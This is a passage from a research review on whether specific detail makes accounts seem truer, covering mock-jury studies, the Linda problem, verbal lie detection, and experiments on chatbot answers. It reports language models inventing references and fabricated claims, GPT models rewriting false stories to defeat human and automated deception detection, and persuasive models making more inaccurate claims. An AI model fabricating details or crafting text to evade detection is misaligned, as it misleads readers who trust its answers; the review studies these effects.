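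Readers rated the precise versions of the stories 72.6 out of 100 for truth, on average, and the vague versions 67.3. This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 1 point to 9. Detail had a larger effect on how readers felt about the narrator. Ratings of trust and empathy averaged 65.0 for the precise versions and 54.7 for the vague ones. Even the vague versions scored well above the midpoint for truth, so readers were inclined to believe both.

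Readers also seem to rely on detail when judging other people's memories of real events. The Psychonomic Society's *Truth is in the words of the beholder* describes a 2025 study by Steven Martinez and colleagues, who sent people through a haunted house and asked them a week later what had happened. New participants then read these recollections in pairs and chose the one they thought was more accurate. They tended to choose the more detailed one, and their choices were unrelated to how well the visitors had remembered the order of events. However, the more detailed recollections also sounded more organised and formal, which readers found convincing too, so we can't tell from this study how much detail alone mattered.

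### When detail makes people suspicious

The effect can change if people think the speaker might be lying. *The impact of a statement* (Freedman, Adam and colleagues, 1996) reports three studies of how a statement affects judgments of someone's guilt. More detail increased the statement's impact over a broad range when the speaker's honesty was not in question, but a medium amount had the most impact when the speaker might have been lying. Bastin and Geurten cite earlier work with a similar result, in which people who suspected deception stopped giving weight to the number of details and sometimes took too many as a sign of a false memory.

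Some kinds of detail make a statement less believable. In two experiments reported in *TMI?* (2022), people were more likely to think a statement was deceptive if it included an excuse or a personal qualification than if it had no extra detail or only details about the task. This was true whether the speaker had a strong or a weak incentive to lie. Nadel and Simon describe another exception from research on police line-ups. When witnesses justified an identification by naming a visible feature, such as the suspect's chin, people judged them less confident than witnesses who simply said they were sure.

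A person asking a chatbot for a reference probably has little reason to suspect a lie. If so, the experiments on honest speakers are the better guide to how that person will read the answer. This is an inference from studies of people.

### The Linda problem

A detail can also make a statement seem more probable when it must make it less so. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which of two statements was more probable:

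- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

The second statement was the choice of 85% of the students. It cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any statements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. Since this is never more than 1, adding B can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. Suppose that, of 1,000 women who fit Linda's description, 20 are bank tellers and 15 of those are active feminists. The probability of the shorter statement is 2% and that of the longer one is 1.5%, even though three-quarters of the tellers are feminists. Tversky and Kahneman call the mistaken choice the conjunction fallacy.

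Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda's description sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" matches her better than "bank teller" does. When students ranked eight statements about Linda, the average rankings for probability and resemblance correlated at 0.98. When the description was removed and Linda was just a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone correctly ranked "bank teller" as more probable than "feminist bank teller". To make an account more believable, the extra detail has to fit something the reader already believes, as Loftus and Palmer's names fit a study of eyewitness memory.

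A detail can also make an account more believable by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman, Mr P., who had a smuggling conviction and was under police investigation. Some students considered the possibility that he had killed an employee, and 23% of them ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. Other students considered the possibility that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% of them ranked it above drug addiction. But killing an employee for that reason cannot be more likely than killing an employee at all.

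Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their estimates averaged 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension, and their estimates averaged 0.47%. Each forecaster saw only one version, like someone reading a single chatbot answer. The second group may have given higher estimates because the invasion suggested a way the suspension could happen, rather than because they trusted a more specific statement.

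Jurors may still be right to trust a detailed witness. Each extra detail makes the witness's whole account less likely to be correct, but being able to supply the detail may be evidence for the central claim. Suppose half of all witnesses identify the right person. If 60% of the accurate witnesses can name the dropped items and only 30% of the mistaken ones can, then two-thirds of the witnesses who name them are right. If both groups name the items equally often, the jury learns nothing from hearing them named. Which case applies depends on the cue validity of detail, which can't be worked out from the conjunction rule.

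### Did people misread the question?

The main objection to the Linda result is that people may have answered a different question. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", a reader could take "bank teller" to mean a teller who is *not* a feminist, and the longer statement could well be more probable than that. Tversky and Kahneman tested several other versions:

| Task | People | Favoured the longer statement |
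|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the shorter one | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate them, as graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Considerably fewer people made the error when the wording ruled out the "not a feminist" reading, so misreading probably explains some of the original result, but more than half still made it. In a separate question about the tennis player Björn Borg, 72% of 93 people thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. When Tversky and Kahneman gave another 56 students possible match results and asked which statements each result fitted, almost all of them interpreted the statements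 in the standard way.

Other critics point out that "probable" can mean something like "plausible" in ordinary speech. Tversky and Kahneman also had people bet on sequences of dice rolls, without using the word. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% chose a sequence that contained another, shorter option and so could not be more likely to win. The meaning of "probable" does not easily explain this result, though betting on dice is also less like judging a written claim.

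The error also becomes much less common when the question asks how many people in a group fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman, who discovered this, attribute it to people seeing more easily that one group contains the other. Their critics say that asking for a count removes the ambiguity in "probable". Both explanations predict fewer errors, so the improvement does not settle the dispute.

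The dispute matters more for whether people reason badly than for how they react to detailed answers. If the students took "probable" to mean "plausible", they made no logical error, but the longer statement still seemed more plausible to them. A rater comparing two chatbot answers may well choose the one that seems more plausible, since the rater isn't asked for a probability.

### Concrete words and exact numbers

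Several of these experiments change what an account contains, but Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke changed only how concretely a claim was worded. In 2010 they reported that people were more likely to believe trivia with a concrete verb, such as "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", than the same claim worded with "is by". (The claim is false, since Lessing wrote the play.) The experiment had 46 participants, and the average difference in belief between the wordings was about half the standard deviation of that difference across participants (an effect size of 0.48).

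Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment in 2019 with much larger samples and a plan published in advance (*The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*). Hansen advised on the materials. Participants rated dozens of statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), and the researchers discarded a rating if the participant already knew whether the statement was true.

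| Experiment | People | Concrete wording | Abstract wording | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 246 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.08 |
| Online | 220 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 0.11 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a very small effect, but not with one near the original size. They apply only to wording, so they don't count against the experiments in which a witness names a specific object or gives a precise time.

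The effect of exact numbers is harder to assess, because none of these experiments varied only a number's precision. Tversky and Kahneman came closest when they asked 105 students about the weight of female students at Stanford. Of these, 68% said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of the women than weighing over 135 pounds. When a different group of 102 was asked which was more common, 78% correctly chose the wider range, over 135 pounds. So people can find a narrow range more typical without thinking it covers more cases. This is a possible reason for a precise figure to sound right, but the students were not judging whether a claim was true.

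### How much difference detail makes

Bastin and Geurten provide the best evidence that detail itself persuades, because their paired stories described the same event at the same length. They found a difference of about 5 points in 100, which is a more reasonable estimate for someone reading a single account than the 41-point difference in guilty verdicts in the Milk Duds experiment. The details in that experiment made a significant difference only when a rival witness admitted to forgetting. Detail may therefore matter more when people compare two accounts than when they read one. That would be important for preference data, but one experiment is not enough to establish it.

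Most of the participants were students, and most of the accounts were invented. In the studies of testimony and memory, the accounts also described events that someone had supposedly seen or experienced, so a precise detail could suggest that the person had been there and remembered it well. A chatbot has not witnessed anything it describes, but readers may make a similar inference about its knowledge when it gives a volume and page number. None of these experiments used a reference as the detail.

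## When is detail a good sign of truth, and when does it stop being one?

Psychologists who study lying usually find that true accounts are more detailed than false ones. The explanations involve how people remember events and what liars fear, so they also suggest when detail should stop being a good sign.

### Why true accounts tend to be richer

*Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reviews several methods that look for this richness. One, reality monitoring, grew out of a theory of memory that Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published in 1981. Memories of real events come from perception, so they tend to include what the person saw, heard or smelled, and where and when things happened. Memories of imagined events come from the person's own thoughts, so they contain more reasoning, such as working out that she must have worn a coat because the night was cold. Researchers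 who apply the theory to lying assume that a liar is describing an imagined event, and they score accounts for sensory details and details of time and place.

Criteria-based content analysis began as a way to assess children's testimony in sexual abuse cases. A trained expert looks for 19 features that should be more common in true statements. Some, such as the total amount of detail or an unexpected complication, are supposed to be hard to invent. Liars leave out others, such as unprompted corrections to their own account, because they think these sound suspicious.

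*Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* (Nahari and Nisin, 2019) describes a dilemma for liars. They know that detail sounds honest, but every detail gives an investigator something to check. They can escape the dilemma by giving plenty of details that nobody can check. The verifiability approach therefore counts the details that someone else could check, such as a named witness, a camera recording, a phone call or a receipt. For example, "I had coffee with Anna Smit in the library café and paid by card" contains at least two such details, while "I had coffee with someone I know" contains none.

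Vrij and colleagues report the average results for each method. The effect size is the gap between the average scores of true and false accounts, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts it into the chance that a randomly chosen true account scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Method | Effect size | Chance that the true account scores higher |
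|---|---|---|
| Reality monitoring | 0.55 | 65% |
| Criteria-based content analysis, adults | 0.55 | 65% |
| Criteria-based content analysis, children | 0.78 | 71% |
| Verifiability approach | 0.42 | 62% |
| Verifiability approach, when the interviewer asks for checkable details | 0.80 | 71% |

If detail were useless, the last column would be 50%. These averages may be somewhat too high. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) warns that researchers have a lot of freedom in how they code statements for such cues, which can produce false positives. Most tests of the verifiability approach also come from a few laboratories, including Vrij's own.

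Liars may give less detail because they can't invent it or because they are reluctant to share it. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment that separates these explanations. Truth-tellers and liars went on the same mission, and interviewers asked them only what they had done. The liars had to hide only their reason for going, so they could describe the whole mission truthfully. They still gave fewer details, so reluctance alone can make an account less detailed.

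Reluctance can also change the kind of detail people give. In *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026) had 145 people follow a target who met two others along the way. Some participants then left out one or both meetings when they reported back. Even in the parts everyone could report truthfully, these liars relied more on general remarks that anyone could make about such an outing, such as "eventually we got to the park".

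### Judging by detail alone

People who try to tell lies from truths are right about 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies that tested whether people would do better by rating only how detailed a statement is.

Many of the statements came from an earlier experiment in which students described what they had just been doing on campus. Half were telling the truth. The others had stolen an exam as part of the experiment and pretended to have been walking around. In the first study, 39 undergraduates read some of these statements. Those who judged truthfulness directly barely separated the truths from the lies (effect size 0.10), while those who rated only how verifiable each statement was separated them well (0.89).

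Studies 2 and 3 repeated this online with 338 people and added a group that rated only detail. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who judged truthfulness gave true statements an average of 27 and lies an average of 25. People who rated only detail gave true statements an average of 37 and lies an average of 15.

Verschuere and colleagues turned the ratings into verdicts by averaging the ratings of each statement and finding the cut-off that best separated truths from lies in one study. They then applied that cut-off to the ratings from the other study, so that it couldn't look accurate just because it fit the data it came from. Direct judgments of truthfulness classified 50–52% of the statements correctly, ratings of detail 65–67%, and ratings of verifiability 69–70%.

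The remaining studies varied the task:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 192 people read German interview transcripts | Effect size of 0.75 for detail, 0.01 for direct judgments |
| 5 | 150 people rated detail, and half knew that some statements were lies | 0.97 for those who knew, 1.02 for those who did not |
| 6 | Interviewers rated detail immediately after talking to 44 people | 91% of truthful and 67% of deceptive statements classified correctly |
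| 7 | 171 people watched videos and rated either detail or how much the speaker looked away | 1.73 for detail, 0.21 for looking away |
| 8 | 99 people used either detail alone or detail and three other cues | 58.9% correct with detail alone, 54.3% with four cues |
| 9 | 382 people did a similar task, with a fixed cut-off for those using detail alone | 66.4% correct with detail alone, 59.1% with four cues |

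Study 7 suggests that concentrating on one cue helps only if the cue is valid. The last two studies seem to show that people are less accurate when they use other cues as well as detail, but this result is weaker than the rest.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Those who used detail alone, with a fixed cut-off for turning their rating into a verdict, were right 67% of the time. Accuracy was 64.2% for those who used four cues and 62.4% for those who used detail alone without a cut-off. Ignoring other cues therefore helped only when people had a cut-off. All three groups rated detail and did better than guessing, so the replication does not cast doubt on the validity of detail itself.

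### How much should a detailed account raise belief?

In the sixth study, students either looked for a place to study on campus or stole an exam, and then all of them claimed to have been looking for a place to study. They had ten minutes to prepare and knew that their statement would be checked. An interviewer who did not know which students were lying encouraged them to talk for ten minutes, then rated the detail from 0 to 10. A rating of 6 or more counted as truthful. This rule correctly classified 21 of the 23 truth-tellers (91%) and 14 of the 21 liars (67%). The other seven liars (33%) gave enough detail to pass as truthful.

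A likelihood ratio compares how often a sign appears when a claim is true with how often it appears when the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(detailed | true) / P(detailed | false) = 0.91 / 0.33 ≈ 2.8

A detailed account was therefore about 2.8 times as likely from a truth-teller as from a liar. To see what this does to a belief, imagine 100 true accounts and 100 false ones. About 91 of the true accounts and 33 of the false ones would count as detailed. A listener who started with even odds and then heard a detailed account should therefore believe it with a probability of

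91 / (91 + 33) ≈ 73%

A lack of detail would be stronger evidence that an account was false than detail would be that it was true. Only 9 of the true accounts would fall below the cut-off, along with 67 of the false ones, so an account below it would have a 9 in 76 chance of being true, or about 12%.

The starting probability also matters. If only 20% of accounts were true, 200 accounts would include 40 true and 160 false ones. About 36 of the true accounts and 53 of the false ones would be detailed, so a detailed account would be true about 41% of the time, which is twice the starting rate but still less than half.

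The ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 44 students. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 5.1, so a 50% probability could rise to anywhere from 60% to 84%.

### Why people miss a useful cue

In these studies, people who judged truthfulness directly did no better than chance. They should have done better if true accounts contain more detail and detail makes witnesses more persuasive to mock jurors.

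One possible reason is that people disagree about what detail means when someone may be lying. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) asked 246 people how lies differ from truths. About 35% thought liars give less detail, 37% thought they give more, and most of the rest expected no difference. Readers who think liars give more detail will trust a detailed account less, and in a group average they can cancel out readers who trust it more.

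People can also notice a cue without using it well. Verschuere and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated statements on 11 cues before judging whether they were true. They correctly rated the true statements as more detailed, but they judged truth no better than chance. Something else about the statements must have outweighed the detail. People often look for signs that are nearly useless, such as averted eyes.

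The mock-jury experiments, by contrast, compare versions of the same testimony, so even a slight reliance on detail shows up in the results. Real statements differ in story, tone and length all at once, which could easily hide the same slight reliance. Judges looking for lies are also suspicious, and Freedman and colleagues found that a large amount of detail had less impact when the speaker might have been lying.

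These explanations are compatible, and none of the experiments tests them against each other. In the lens model's terms, detail was a valid cue, but judges without guidance made little use of it. The same people could still be misled by detail in a setting where it was not a valid cue and they had no reason to be suspicious.

### Lies inside true stories

Many of these experiments compare true accounts with accounts whose main events are false. According to *A Scoping Review of the Literature on Embedded Truths and Lies*, which covers 43 studies, wholly false statements are extremely rare in investigative interviews. Most lies are embedded lies, which are false elements inside otherwise truthful accounts. One tactic of professional deceivers is to present false claims together with accurate ones. In three experiments with 817 people in total, *Dressing-up disinformation* found evidence that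 the accurate claims make the false ones more believable.

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, later published as *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis* (2025), collected such accounts from 1,042 people. Each person wrote a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a job interview or a car accident, and a version with lies that would gain them some advantage. They then marked the parts they had made up. That makes 2,084 statements, although the abstract gives 2,088.

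One participant described a crash with a driver who had ignored a stop sign. In the version meant to bring a larger payout, the participant's mother also had a badly hurt leg. Both versions gave much the same details about a dog, the traffic, the junction and the other driver's age. Checking those details would reveal little about the injury, on which the payout depended.

On average, false parts made up about a third of the words in a deceptive account, and about 36% of those parts came from the writer's own past experiences. This would weaken the reality-monitoring argument, because a writer could fill a false account with sensory details remembered from a different, real event.

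Loconte and Kleinberg trained several computer models to tell the two kinds of statement apart. The best, a version of the openly available language model Llama-3-8B, was right 64% of the time. An older model that had reached 79% accuracy on earlier collections of true and false statements reached only 56% on these. It labelled 76% of the true statements as truthful, but also 65% of the deceptive ones. A "truthful" verdict from this model therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.76 / 0.65, or about 1.2, which raises a 50% probability that a statement is true to only 54%.

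These models used many features of the writing, so their accuracy does not show how well detail alone separates true statements from false ones. The deceptive statements were slightly longer, averaging 145 words compared with 132 for the truthful ones. They referred to time, place and movement more often than truthful statements when the subject was a car accident or a speeding fine, but less often when it was a job interview. Loconte and Kleinberg suggest that the study's instructions encouraged writers to add detail to their lies.

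Vrij and colleagues, by contrast, write that people telling embedded lies give fewer sensory and contextual details than truth-tellers. The setting may explain some of this disagreement. A suspect facing an interviewer has more reason to fear that someone will check the story than a person writing online about a speeding fine does.

### When false accounts gain as much detail

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested what happens when a liar has help from a language model. They used 505 stories about personal events, 243 by writers who remembered a real event and 262 by writers who read a short summary of someone else's event and invented a first-person account of it.

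In the first study by Kleinberg and colleagues, 981 people each read ten stories and rated either detail or truthfulness. For the original stories, ratings of detail separated the true from the false with an effect size of 0.30, but direct judgments of truthfulness did not separate them. The effect for detail was much smaller than the 0.97 in the fifth study by Verschuere and colleagues. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that stories from people's lives may be harder to judge than accounts of a walk around campus, and that the earlier interviews had encouraged people to give detail.

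They then had GPT-4-turbo rewrite the false stories in two ways to make them seem truthful. Ratings of detail no longer reliably separated the true stories from either set of rewritten ones, with effect sizes of 0.21 and 0.09. People who judged truthfulness directly rated one set of rewritten false stories as more truthful than the true stories.

The second study tested whether it matters whom the rewriting is meant to fool. A newer model, GPT-4o, produced one set of rewritten stories aimed at human readers and another aimed at a simple program that classifies stories by their words. The true stories were unchanged. A new group of 302 people rated the detail in the stories from 0 to 10, and the program classified them.

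| Target of the rewriting | Detail in true stories | Detail in rewritten false stories | Effect size | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 6.87 | 6.93 | −0.04 | 51% when it was the target, 63% here |
| The program | 7.07 | 6.53 | 0.36 | 51% |

When the rewriting was aimed at human readers, the accuracy of people using the detail rule fell to chance. When it was aimed at the program, they did about as well as they had with the original stories. The stories aimed at human readers averaged 242 words, compared with 360 for the true stories, but people rated them as equally detailed. Nobody had warned the readers that a model might have altered some of the stories, and Kleinberg and colleagues think a warning might have helped.

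The readers may have rated detail perfectly well. It had stopped being useful because the false stories now contained as much of it as the true ones. If 91% of true accounts and 91% of false accounts count as detailed, then

likelihood ratio = 0.91 / 0.91 = 1

and out of 100 true and 100 false accounts, 91 of each would pass. A listener who started with even odds would still have even odds after hearing a detailed account. The bottom row of the next table uses invented numbers for a setting in which false accounts are the more detailed ones.

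| Setting | True accounts that are detailed | False accounts that are detailed | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus interviews | 91% | 33% | 2.8 | 73% | 41% |
| Equal detail in true and false accounts | 91% | 91% | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| More detail in false accounts | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% | 14% |

### Do the results apply to a chatbot's answers?

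Verschuere and colleagues limit their conclusion to statements about past events, made when truth-tellers are willing and able to give specifics. They think other cues may work better elsewhere, such as in detecting fake news. None of the experiments on lying tested factual answers from a language model, so their results apply to those answers only if the reasons behind the results also hold there.

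The argument from memory does not directly apply to models, because a model answering a question about a study never saw or heard what it describes. The nearest equivalent to witnessing something is how often the fact appeared in the model's training text. In the references Niimi examined, that frequency seemed to affect whether GPT-4.1's details were correct much more than whether it gave any.

The argument from fear of being caught applies even less well to chatbots. A liar may avoid naming a witness because an investigator could phone that witness, but a chatbot has no comparable reason to leave out a title or volume number, even though anyone can look these up. Under the verifiability approach, the invented Loftus and Palmer reference would look honest because it names two people, a journal and a year. Readers can still check these details, but their presence alone is poor evidence that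 the paper exists.

Inventing details is also easy for a language model, so the rewritten stories are a closer parallel to chatbot answers than the campus interviews are. The parallel is not exact, because someone had asked a model to make those stories convincing, and detail remained somewhat useful when the rewrites were not aimed at human readers. But people had written all the true stories in that experiment. When one chatbot writes both the true and the false answers, they will tend to have the same style and a similar amount of detail.

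Detail could be a good sign of truth if a model usually declines to answer when it lacks the fact. Suppose a chatbot gives a full biography for 95% of the people it has learned about and 20% of those it hasn't. A full biography is then 4.75 times as likely (0.95 / 0.20) if the chatbot has learned about the person than if it hasn't. If a chatbot writes a full biography for every name, a full biography is equally likely in both cases and gives no evidence either way. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* found both kinds of behaviour, so the same amount of detail can be stronger evidence from one model than from another.

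If a chatbot supplies a complete reference whenever a user asks for one, the completeness of the reference has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the reference is real. Some details may even be evidence of falsehood, such as the prominent names in the invented references that Zhao and colleagues studied.

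## How do specific claims from AI systems affect what people believe?

Researchers have also measured three outcomes when people read text from language models. Some studies measured belief by asking participants whether an answer was accurate. Others asked how much participants trusted an answer. The largest experiments measured opinion change, or how far participants' agreement with a political position moved after a conversation with a model. One outcome can change without the others. A reader may trust an answer because it lists references, without having a view on any one statement in it. Someone else may come to favor a policy more after a long conversation without believing a particular figure the model gave.

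### Answers that are slightly wrong

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested belief directly in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general questions correctly, then write two false versions of each answer, one with subtle fabrications and one with obvious ones. In one example, the subtle version changed a colour from white to a "pale violet hue", while the obvious version changed it to neon green and called this a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide".

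Each of 419 people saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated each one from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). They could also press "like" or "dislike".

| Version of the answer | Average rating | Judged correctly | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.99 | 72% | 71% | 10% |
| Subtly false | 3.21 | 29% | 52% | 28% |
| Obviously false | 2.43 | 53% | 34% | 48% |

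A judgment counted as correct if a person rated a true answer 4 or 5, or a false one 1 or 2, so random clicking would score 40%. People scored only 29% on the subtly false answers. The other 71% includes people who were unsure as well as those who believed the answers, because a rating of 3 meant "unsure" and counted as a miss. The average rating of 3.21 suggests that readers were undecided but leaned slightly towards belief.

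People believed the obvious versions less than the subtle ones. The two differed both in how much of the text was false and in how plausible the false part was, so the experiment can't show whether the subtle versions did better because more of their text was true or because their false claims were more plausible. In the colour example, the central claim is false in both versions, and the obvious version has more detail. This fits the lesson of the Linda problem that extra detail makes a claim more convincing only if it suits what the reader already thinks.

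When participants later explained why they had judged some answers to be fabricated, about 71% mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of users, 68% had encountered false output from a language model, and more than half of those named poor content quality as the main way to recognise it. An invented paper credited to real authors and a real journal may be hard to verify, but it has none of the other faults. Users can also describe only the errors they noticed. One user said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

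In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, about half of the participants saw a warning beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. They caught 32% of the subtly false answers, compared with 25% for people who saw no warning, and 57% of the obviously false ones, compared with 48%. The warning did not lower their ratings of true answers, but it had no significant effect on how often people clicked "like" on false ones. More than half of the subtly false answers got a "like". The buttons imitated those in ChatGPT, whose developer uses the clicks to improve its models.

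*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that people could not detect fabrications at all. Participants read model-written explanations of how an artificial agent behaved, and whether they perceived a fabrication was not significantly related to whether one was present. But the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of perceiving a fabrication when one was present ranges from about a quarter of the odds when none was present to ten times those odds, which is consistent with both complete inability and considerable skill.

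### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. They used multiple-choice academic questions and short trivia questions, which they chose so that the models would often be wrong. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, Google's PaLM 2 got 50%, and a model in the GPT-4o family got 63%.

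For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the model's answer before having the model write an explanation. In one experiment, participants read the model's default explanation and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In another, the researchers asked for explanations in every combination of three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

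Participants were therefore relying on length, which was not a valid cue. However, a longer explanation may contain more specifics or just more words. Bastin and Geurten separated detail from length, but they used stories about personal memories, not a chatbot's answers.

People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when an explanation opened with language that matched the model's internal confidence. So the models' internal probabilities contained useful information that their default explanations did not convey.

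### References that lead nowhere

Researchers can add references to an answer without changing its wording, so the effect of references is easier to isolate than the effect of length. Li and Aral (2025) did this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that appear with search results, and covered nine queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines.

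Some participants saw answers with references and others saw answers without them. When an answer had references, the researchers chose at random whether these were valid or invalid (for example, invented or broken). Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined the five ratings into a trust score.

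References increased people's trust in AI answers and their willingness to share them with a friend. Invalid references had as much effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education.

These participants treated references as a reason to trust an answer, whether or not the references were real. Most of them may not have checked, since a broken link looks normal until someone opens it. The experiment does not show that references made anyone believe a false central claim, because the researchers varied the references but not the truth of the answer. Two of the five ratings, accuracy and believability, come close to measuring belief, but completeness does not, since an answer with references arguably is more complete.

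Li and Aral found that participants trusted the same text less when it was presented as an AI answer than when it was presented as an ordinary search result. Participants who trusted AI search more also spent less time evaluating its results, so readers who are more inclined to accept an invented reference may also be less likely to discover that it is invented.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found much the same in a live experiment. Participants received answers from a commercial chatbot with no citations, one citation or five, and the citations were either relevant or random. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. A random citation is easier to expose than a well-made fabrication, because anyone who opens it can see that it is unrelated to the answer.

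Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. Ding and colleagues expected such a link because they regard trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. Participants chose whether to check, so the result doesn't establish whether checking lowered their trust or whether those who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it.

### Counting claims in political conversations

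The largest body of evidence is on opinion change. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to persuade them of it, typically for nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

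They also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Some told the model to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen before arguing. The most effective told it to supply facts and evidence, and it moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. (The advantage may not extend to every model. In other political experiments, instructions of this kind made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less so.)

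The researchers had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from the messages, 466,769 in total. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores of 50 or below as inaccurate. Two professional fact-checkers did the same work on 198 messages. Their average results correlated with the models' at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, which is good agreement for this kind of task.

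Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion. The correlation across the eight instructions was 0.77, but its interval is extremely wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change, with a narrower interval of 0.23 to 0.38. The pattern was similar when the researchers used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the number of claims.

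The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also argue more clearly or stay closer to the subject, so some of the persuasion attributed to the claims in this analysis may come from those changes.

The researchers then used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, based on the AI model, instruction and training behind each one. The figures in the last two rows of this table are approximate because they are products of the published averages.

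| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Accurate claims | about 4.7 | about 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims | about 0.9 | about 6.8 |

At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 points of the 6.5-point difference between the two columns. But about 11 of the extra claims in the most persuasive conversations were accurate and about 6 were inaccurate, so either kind could have been responsible.

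Accuracy also fell when the researchers told models to use evidence. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that asking a model for more references lowered the share it got right. A model that has to produce 25 facts instead of 10 probably has to include some it has not learned well.

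### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this by comparing the average results of all their experimental conditions. They estimated an equation of this form:

opinion change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

An extra accurate claim adds one to the first count only, so it is associated with a change of b. An extra inaccurate claim adds one to both counts, so it is associated with a change of b + c. If false claims persuaded people better than true ones, c would be positive.

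It was negative in all four sets of conversations, and significantly so in the first and last:

| Conversations | One more accurate claim (b) | Difference if it is inaccurate (c) | One more inaccurate claim (b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation (13 models) | +1.21 | −3.45 | −2.24 |
| Study 1, second conversation (GPT-4o) | +0.43 | −0.20 | +0.23 |
| Study 2 (5 models) | +0.49 | −0.35 | +0.14 |
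| Study 3 (4 models) | +0.31 | −0.30 | +0.01 |

The first row probably reflects the weakness of some models more than the effect of false claims. It includes a very small model that got only about 40% of its claims right, and small models were less persuasive in general. Model size is a less likely explanation for the last row, because all four of its models were large. In that row, an extra accurate claim was associated with about a third of a point of opinion change, and an extra inaccurate claim with almost none. The figures in the last column are imprecise because each is the sum of two uncertain estimates.

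In another test, the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B, a large openly available model, to use fabricated information. It changed opinions by 0.7 points less than the same model did under the ordinary instruction to use evidence, but the difference was not significant. The test was weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

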